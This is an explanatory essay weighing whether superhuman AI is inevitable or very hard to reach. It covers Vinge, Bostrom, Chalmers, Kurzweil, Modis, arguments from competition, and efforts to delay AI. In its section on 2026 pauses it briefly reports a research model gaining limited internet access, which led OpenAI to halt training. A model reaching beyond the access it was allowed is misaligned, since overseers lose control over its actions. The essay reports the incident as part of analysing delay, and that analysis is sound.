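# Is the singularity inevitable or very hard to reach? The two claims and how forecasters weigh them

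## What do the two claims say, and can both be true?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Most people who expect it think it will come from machines that are more intelligent than their makers and design still better machines. Some thinkers make the inevitability claim, that superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) is coming whatever particular people choose. Others make the difficulty claim, that building it needs very large effort, a long time or ideas nobody yet has. A few make the impossibility claim, that no amount of effort would produce it. The inevitability and difficulty claims sometimes conflict, and then one side is badly wrong. But "inevitable" and "hard" each have several meanings, some of which are compatible, so the two sides are often answering different questions.

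### Good, Vinge and the vocabulary

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster or larger than the last. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed, but he rated it only "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.

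Vinge gave the singularity its present meaning. The earliest use that the compilers of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity* (2023), list is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote there, and he compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole, closed to our understanding. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, only faster. For Vinge the cause had to be something smarter than a human. (Some people now use the word more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we were already in the singularity, while denying that it had any single tipping point.)

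*Making AI Inevitable*, by the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), calls the *Omni* piece the first published assertion that the singularity is inevitable. Ten years after that piece, Vinge said that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." In a remark quoted in Elon University's profile of him, he called his claim "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than humans will soon follow. These are three different claims, and a critic could reject the claim that the singularity is inevitable while accepting that it will happen if it is possible and that smarter machines will soon follow human-level ones.

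Human-level AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with people and judging wisely to doing original science. His definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

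### Four meanings of "inevitable"

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means little more than "possible in principle", because nothing in nature forbids superhuman AI. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where participants generally agreed that minds can exist in non-biological material but disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case, Vinge reckoned, the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. People can therefore agree that superhuman AI is possible and still disagree widely about when it will arrive.

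More often people mean that superhuman AI is certain if research continues. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls the general version of this idea the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions change the order and timing but not the final list, since general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom notes that the conjecture is not true by definition, because a technology might break no physical law and still be so difficult that endless effort never reached it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, while research went on elsewhere. The conjecture also covers only whether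 humanity obtains a capability, not whether it uses it.

A third meaning is that people could not prevent superhuman AI even if they tried. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would make this so. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, holds a milder view. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot stave off superintelligence but can delay it to 2040 through an international deal and a verified slowdown.

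Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, denies that the outcome is settled. He says that only the United States and China are in the race, and that two companies in one city make up the frontier of AI. Those companies need hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and the few people able to do the work move among the same employers. He adds that rich societies already forgo valuable things, such as nuclear power, out of caution, and that China has as much reason as anyone to avoid a catastrophe. This is a good argument about the next several years but a weaker one about the next several centuries, because if Bostrom is right that general progress makes hard things easy, the cost that keeps the field so small will not last. Borretti partly concedes this when he says that nobody controls what the world looks like in a million years and that his concern is with what people build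 now. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced one another to it.

The last meaning is certainty by a named date. Borretti calls this "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so a person might call AGI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He thinks both of those claims are false, but the notation is useful because it helps prevent a common mistake. Some people go straight from "it will happen eventually" to "so we may as well build it today", but nearly anything will happen eventually, including human extinction. Few forecasters claim literal certainty by a date. Vinge expressed strong confidence rather than certainty when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

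### Three meanings of "hard"

"Hard" can mean that a goal takes a great deal of effort but people can more or less see the route, as with digging a tunnel under a mountain range. Borretti's picture of AI development, with vast spending and a steady succession of known methods, fits this sense.

"Very hard" can also mean that ideas are missing. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that if his own prediction failed, the plausible explanation would be that we never figured out how to "do the software". More money does not reliably produce missing ideas, and nobody can say how far away an unknown idea is. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport makes a related but narrower claim, that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, are not able to create superintelligent AI. His claim could still be true if another laboratory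 succeeded in a later decade with a different method.

Finally, some people say "hard" when they mean impossible. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn are the usual examples. Fisher and Severini attribute to them the view that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, so a non-biological version may be impossible.

### Which pairs contradict each other

Setting the meanings against one another gives twelve pairs.

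| | Much effort | Missing ideas | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible in principle** | Compatible | Compatible | Contradictory, unless the obstacle is endless difficulty and no law of nature |
| **Certain if research continues** | Compatible | Compatible, if research would find the ideas | Contradictory |
| **Impossible to prevent** | Compatible | Compatible | Contradictory, unless the claim is only "if it can happen, it will" |
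| **Certain by a named date** | Depends on the date | Contradictory, unless someone knows when the ideas will come | Contradictory |

The conflicts lie almost entirely in the right-hand column and the bottom row. If superhuman AI is impossible, nearly every form of the inevitability claim is false. And a person can't consistently be certain of a date while accepting that the work depends on discoveries nobody knows how to date. In the other cells, both claims can be true. Vinge held both positions in his 2007 talk. He devoted it to futures in which the software never comes, but still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

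However, one pair of claims in the table is in tension, even though both can be true. "It takes enormous effort" is evidence against "nobody can prevent it", because a technology that needs hundreds of billions of dollars and a few thousand rare specialists gives regulators far more to control than one that a lone programmer could build on a laptop. The claim that nobody can prevent AI is therefore more plausible if AI is also fairly easy to build, at least eventually.

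### Almost certain in the end, unlikely soon

Numerical examples make it easier to see when both claims can be true, and these examples use three terms. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a credence of 0.8 equals odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

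Suppose the hazard rate for superhuman AI is 1% a year and never changes. (The figure is arbitrary; how anyone would estimate the true one is a separate problem.) The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99. The chance of getting through n years without it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of arrival within n years is

P(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Over ten years this comes to about 10%, or odds of roughly 9 to 1 against. Over a hundred years it is 63%, and over a thousand it is more than 99.9%, or about 23,000 to 1 in favour. One person can therefore say "it almost certainly won't happen this decade" and another "it is almost certain to happen", and both can be using the same calculation.

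In a shorter chapter with the same title and year as his 2009 essay, Bostrom writes that people who doubt that radical technologies will come should ask themselves whether they doubt ultimate feasibility or only the timescale. With the 1% annual hazard, the probability of arrival is about 40% within fifty years and 87% within two hundred, and arrival within ten thousand years is practically certain. If the goal is ten times harder, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the probability is under 10% within a century but still over 99.9% within ten thousand years. Bostrom also notes that a person who kept the mortality risk of a 20-year-old forever would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. Death for such a person would be like the technology in these examples, unlikely in the next decade but almost certain eventually.

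The near-certainty holds only if the goal is possible and effort never stops. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that superhuman AI is possible can't put the chance of ever reaching it above 80%, however long the effort lasts. And if each year carries a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance that the effort ends for good, through war, collapse, a ban or loss of interest, the chance of ever reaching the goal is only about one half.

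The difficulty itself might also end the effort. A singularity that is very hard to reach might then never happen, even if no law of nature rules it out. In a scenario Vinge described in 2007, ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Nobody can make use of better hardware, so demand for it falls, manufacturers slow their improvements, and eventually basic research stagnates too. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

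The word "steady" also assumes that the hazard, the chance of success in a given year if it hasn't happened yet, doesn't fall over time. If the hazard starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, as it might if the easy discoveries came first, the chance of ever succeeding is about 39%, even if the goal is possible and effort never stops. Success is eventually certain only if the hazard does not fall too fast, and whether it falls depends on how research works.

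### Who stands where

Fisher and Severini sort the participants into two camps, each with a strong and a weak version. "Transformationalists" largely take for granted that AI development could soon reach AGI and remake society. Strong transformationalists, including Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think this is inevitable. Kurzweil argues that the singularity follows from a supposed law of accelerating technological progress. Weak transformationalists think the outcome is likely. Fisher and Severini's example is Bostrom, who said it depended on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He expected both conditions to hold but said neither was guaranteed.

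The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak skeptics also want to forecast technology over long periods but dispute the rate or the model. Theodore Modis, for instance, argues that growth that looks exponential is usually the steep middle of an S-curve and will level off. Strong skeptics think such long-range forecasts are meaningless, or at least a poor use of time compared with working on present obstacles. Fisher and Severini count the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden as a strong skeptic. They see something similar in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

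"Strong" does not mean the same thing in both camps. A strong transformationalist has a credence close to 1, but a strong skeptic need not have a credence close to 0. Boden objects to forecasting itself, and someone who does that may decline to give any number. Fisher and Severini also count as strong skeptics Searle and McGinn, whose arguments do point towards zero. The label therefore groups people who believe the singularity cannot happen with people who refuse to guess, although the two positions give a forecaster very different evidence.

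Fisher and Severini find that every position depends on answers, stated or not, to three questions. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could we tell if we had made one? Over what time span does it make sense to predict technology? Do innovations grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back? For the last question, they sketch three possible worlds. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is the singularity. In the arithmetic above, the hazard rate falls year by year in a stagnating world and rises in a singularity world.

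They also say that the answers are not open to scientific proof, and that the strongest transformationalist view rests on something closer to faith than to science. This seems fair as a criticism of certainty, but less convincing as a description of the whole dispute. On bottlenecks and innovations, they themselves cite economists who have measured how much research a given advance takes. Such measurements can't prove anything about the year 2100, but forecasters don't need proof, only evidence that can change their credences.

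### Existing, in use, changing society

Some forecasts only appear to conflict, because they predict different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, widely used products and workflows include it. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

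The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be as slow, since software spreads over existing networks almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. The term AGI also causes confusion, because the definitions they list range from doing most economically valuable work to automating nearly all AI research, and a system could meet one definition years before another.

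Defining the terms clearly does not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

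## Why do some people think superhuman AI is bound to come?

People who think superhuman AI is bound to come usually give one or more of four reasons. First, evolution has already produced intelligent brains, so engineers should be able to produce intelligent machines. Second, technology has been improving at an accelerating rate for a very long time. Third, whoever builds superhuman AI stands to gain so much that somebody is sure to try. Fourth, nobody can stop everyone else from trying. These reasons support different parts of the inevitability claim. For example, the existence of brains is evidence that superhuman AI is possible, while competition is evidence that people will keep working on it.

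### Evolution did it, so engineers can

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the first reason into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

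1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers names disinclination, active prevention and disasters such as a nuclear war. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then amount to little more than "superintelligence will come unless something prevents it". For example, if people turn out to lack the ability to build AI, the first premise is false, and he does not count that as a defeater.

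Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from emulation and evolution. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers deny that the brain is a machine of this kind, or that a simulation of one would think. Chalmers avoids part of that dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

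The second premise requires that people first build AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. But machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process could probably produce it.

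The third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising target for critics. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the gains continue forever but never total more than about 21%. He replies that small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is striking, but it is only one, and nobody has measured how far it generalises.

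In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper and kept his conclusion that there will be superintelligence within centuries unless particular defeating conditions hold. This is weaker than the inevitability claim, which also requires that reluctance and prohibition fail to prevent superintelligence. Chalmers considers those two the most likely defeating conditions.

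### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) set out to measure a gap in the evolutionary argument. Suppose workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still look back and see that evolution produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on most planets with life. Nobody can observe the failures, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has no one to ask the question. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that we evolved may not tell us which kind of universe we live in.

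How much damage it does depends on what people may infer from their own existence, which is an unsettled problem in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, if it lands heads, or a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. You know this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Heads is then a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. You should therefore have thought tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learned your room number, and learning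 it brings you back to even odds.

The evolutionary argument is very strong for someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption. Far more observers like us exist if intelligence evolves easily, so under this assumption our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that such a person should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not that hard, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a factor of a trillion trillion. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world after observing almost none of it. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it exists.

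Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence doesn't settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom turn to evidence that a selection effect could not have produced. Observers are guaranteed to find that their own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence needs, but they have no such guarantee about other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. Evolution therefore seems to get fairly easily from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal. It may still have been very hard to get the nervous system, which evolved only once, or to get from a clever animal to a human.

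The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to match the time a planet stays habitable. It could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect humans to have appeared earlier in Earth's history. So it is probably far longer, and intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

But there is a limit to how lucky Earth can have been. Suppose that evolution had to pass n "hard steps" in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets where everything happens before the habitable period T runs out, the share that finish by time t is therefore

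(t / T)ⁿ

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of perhaps 5.6 billion available. If there were seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that completed them all in time would finish as early as Earth did, so Earth's timing would be unremarkable. If there were a hundred, only about three in ten billion of those planets would finish that early. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with a long series of them. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

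Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. The part about evolution from early nervous systems onwards holds up best. It also matters most for AI, since engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the living cell.

Shulman and Bostrom are less encouraging about copying evolution by brute force. They estimated that simulating a billion years of activity in all the world's nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The best supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Commodity computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years, a pace that would add about fifteen zeros in a century and barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders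 of magnitude. Without brute force, the argument must also assume that people are good at finding shortcuts, and biology provides no evidence for that. So the existence of brains is strong evidence against impossibility and moderate evidence against extreme difficulty, but it hardly helps anyone estimate a date.

### Kurzweil's exponentials and Modis's S-curves

People who want to predict a date have often looked to trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the products of each stage to create the next. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. In his view, each method improves exponentially until it reaches its limits, and then inventors find a new one that continues the exponential growth. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end no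 later than 2019, but this did not trouble him because he thought another method would take over.

His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The integrated circuit was the fifth method in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, each of which gave way to a better one.

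Kurzweil then extends the pattern from computing to progress in general. He thinks its rate doubles every decade, so that 25 years would bring a century of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of it. These sums credit every decade with the rate reached at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the totals fall to about 67 and 15,000 years of progress. This correction barely weakens his argument, but a more serious problem is that nobody can measure a "year of progress" the way they can measure a computer's speed. People made such extrapolations long before computers existed. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams began in 1904 with the doubling of coal extraction, derived a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that progress would be close to vertical by 2025.

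The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left. The simplest version is the logistic function,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the final ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Rabbits in a fenced field grow in this way, as do epidemics and the sales of many new products. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, and even at 5% or 1% of the ceiling the data look much the same. Early data therefore can't tell a forecaster how high the ceiling is.

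Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that growth continues across a chain of technologies, each building on the one before. Modis answers that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts this too but thinks the flattening will come only after the singularity. If so, they disagree only about how high the larger curve rises before it flattens.

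Modis argues that nothing can have a serious impact on society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size, just as rabbits may still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of a tree's full height. He places the start of serious impact for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which left room for at most a fourteenfold increase. But he had set the transistor curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Computers also fit his rule poorly. Kurzweil's graph includes a machine that tabulated the 1890 census and one that broke German codes in the Second World War, and both mattered a great deal even though they had a tiny fraction of the power of a later desktop computer.

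Modis's forecast about the internet is a better test, because the outcome is now known. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he declared the boom years over, with 68% of Americans online. In his 2012 chapter, he wrote that American use had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92% and still rising. Modis had described his forecast as notional and said that new data could change the curve. Still, he got the ceiling wrong in a case that should have been easy, since a share of the population does have a maximum and he had chosen the right kind of curve.

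If an expert in S-curves can misjudge the ceiling of a quantity that cannot exceed 100%, estimated ceilings for technology as a whole deserve little trust. But Kurzweil also fits a curve to the past and assumes that the future will stay on it. His chain of S-curves continues only if somebody invents the next method every time, and four successful transitions between computing methods are a short record on which to base a law. Faster hardware is also not the same thing as intelligence. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the singularity, thought in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a bad guide to dates.

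### Competition and simultaneous invention

A trend continues only if people keep working on it, and Vinge argues that competition will keep them working. Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

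Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil go much further in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they believe that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least roughly, and that people who resist it can only delay it.

Their evidence begins with simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that single ones needed special explanation. Whole societies also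 develop in similar ways. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, tax bureaucracies and monumental stone buildings. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They use economics to explain where all this leads. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Machines that replace workers will therefore outcompete machines that merely help them, and a country that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind. (Their conclusion is about the automation of all jobs, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.)

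Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had chosen another career, we would still have telephones. But simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence that people invent everything they could, because the examples are all things that somebody did invent, and an invention that everyone overlooks leaves no rival patents to count. This is another selection effect, like the one in the evolutionary argument. The examples also don't help us judge whether the prerequisites for superhuman AI are in place, which is what people who make the difficulty claim doubt.

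Luke Drago named his essay *Technocalvinism* after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. The essay gives some of the missing examples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya had no carts, though they built raised and paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen made a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for the Romans' exceptionally durable concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

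Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. The Apollo programme produced technologies that might otherwise have taken decades longer. He points out that so few people can advance the frontier of AI that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. The choices of those few people therefore matter.

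These examples refute the claim that technologies must come in a fixed order, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that somebody will eventually build superhuman AI. The wheel did reach Mexico, and engineers did work out how to make Roman concrete again. Solar power and Apollo show that people can speed up a technology, but the inevitability claim is undermined only if people can prevent one permanently. Drago anticipates part of this reply, saying that the claim becomes unfalsifiable if the determinist can wait forever, which is a fair complaint about any forecast without a date.

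Drago's other objection is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, but when they discuss exceptions they say only that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago points out that whenever people give up a technology, they can then say it wasn't advantageous enough. The argument could be repaired by judging a technology's advantages before knowing whether people will give it up. AI is a good candidate for such a test because both sides already agree that its advantages would be enormous.

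Drago suspects that Barnett and colleagues say automation is inevitable in order to recruit people, and their essay does end with an invitation to apply for jobs. If they truly believed it was inevitable, he says, they wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. That doesn't follow, because someone can be sure a gold rush is coming and still want to get there first. Drago has a business interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. We can't judge who is right from either side's business plans.

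### Can anybody stop it?

If rivals will always continue, efforts to stop AI are futile. Kurzweil put this view strongly in January 2020, in a remark quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream and said that none of them had held up these technologies for even one week. Barnett and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that societies can delay or regulate a powerful technology but think they can't forgo it altogether. The cases they discuss, together with what each seems to show, are these:

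| Technology | What people did | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers | Protestantism kept growing | Neither delay nor prevention |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain banned exports | Smugglers took the designs abroad | Some delay at most |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments tried to limit their spread | Many countries built them anyway | Slower spread, no prevention |
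| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulators imposed heavy restrictions | The industry nearly came to an end | Long delay |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | The United States classed it as a munition and prosecuted developers | The effort collapsed within five years | Short delay at most |
| Human cloning | Countries around the world stopped it | Nobody has developed it in about a generation | Prevention so far |

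Nuclear power and cloning are the best cases for people who think AI can be stopped. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. They also argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is a weak test. Both replies are reasonable. If they are right, none of the six cases shows anyone giving up a technology that promised a quick, large and irreplaceable advantage. But six cases make a small sample, and the people who chose them had a thesis to defend. Nuclear weapons are also a less clear case than they suggest. Only nine countries have them eighty years after the first bomb, so the pressure against them has had some effect, though it began too late to prevent their invention.

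Modis suggests that growth might also slow because societies react, without anyone planning it, against runaway trends such as deadly car accidents and overpopulation. He thinks the environmentalists who fought nuclear power in the 1980s may really have been reacting to how fast it was expanding. Something similar could happen with AI, and by 2025 there was organised resistance to it.

In October of that year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement was not binding, and the leading companies continued to train more capable models. So far it has not delayed or prevented anything, though a petition can have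 an effect later if it changes what governments are willing to do.

OpenAI has voluntarily paused some of its work twice. Axios reported that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses lasted longer than Kurzweil's one week, but they were delays at one company, which resumed work after tightening its controls.

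In September OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI had delayed the use of a capability it had already built. That may matter a great deal for safety, but it is poor evidence that anyone can stop a capability from being built.

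On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced AI, as *Claims Journal* reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. The case is only weeks old and has not yet stopped any development. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is the situation Vinge and the West Point cadets had in mind.

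Only an agreement between governments would deal with that problem, and the United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. Neither government announced any limit on how capable AI may become, so the talks don't count as delay or prevention. But they do show that the two main rivals are willing to discuss the subject, and Vinge's argument relies heavily on the assumption that rivals cannot cooperate.

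The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore includes no prevention, only delays of weeks that one company imposed on itself. This does not show that prevention is impossible, because no government in these cases ordered a halt that companies or rivals then defied. But prevention is much harder than delay because it has to succeed every year. If an international ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 82% chance of lasting a decade but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Such a ban could easily achieve the delay until 2040 that the AI Futures Project thinks possible and still fail to prevent superhuman AI in the long run.

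### A high chance or a certainty?

Someone can find each step of Chalmers's argument likely and still be far from certain of its conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 90% confident in each of his three premises, given the ones before it, and 90% confident that no disaster, change of heart or ban will get in the way. The probability of superintelligence is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

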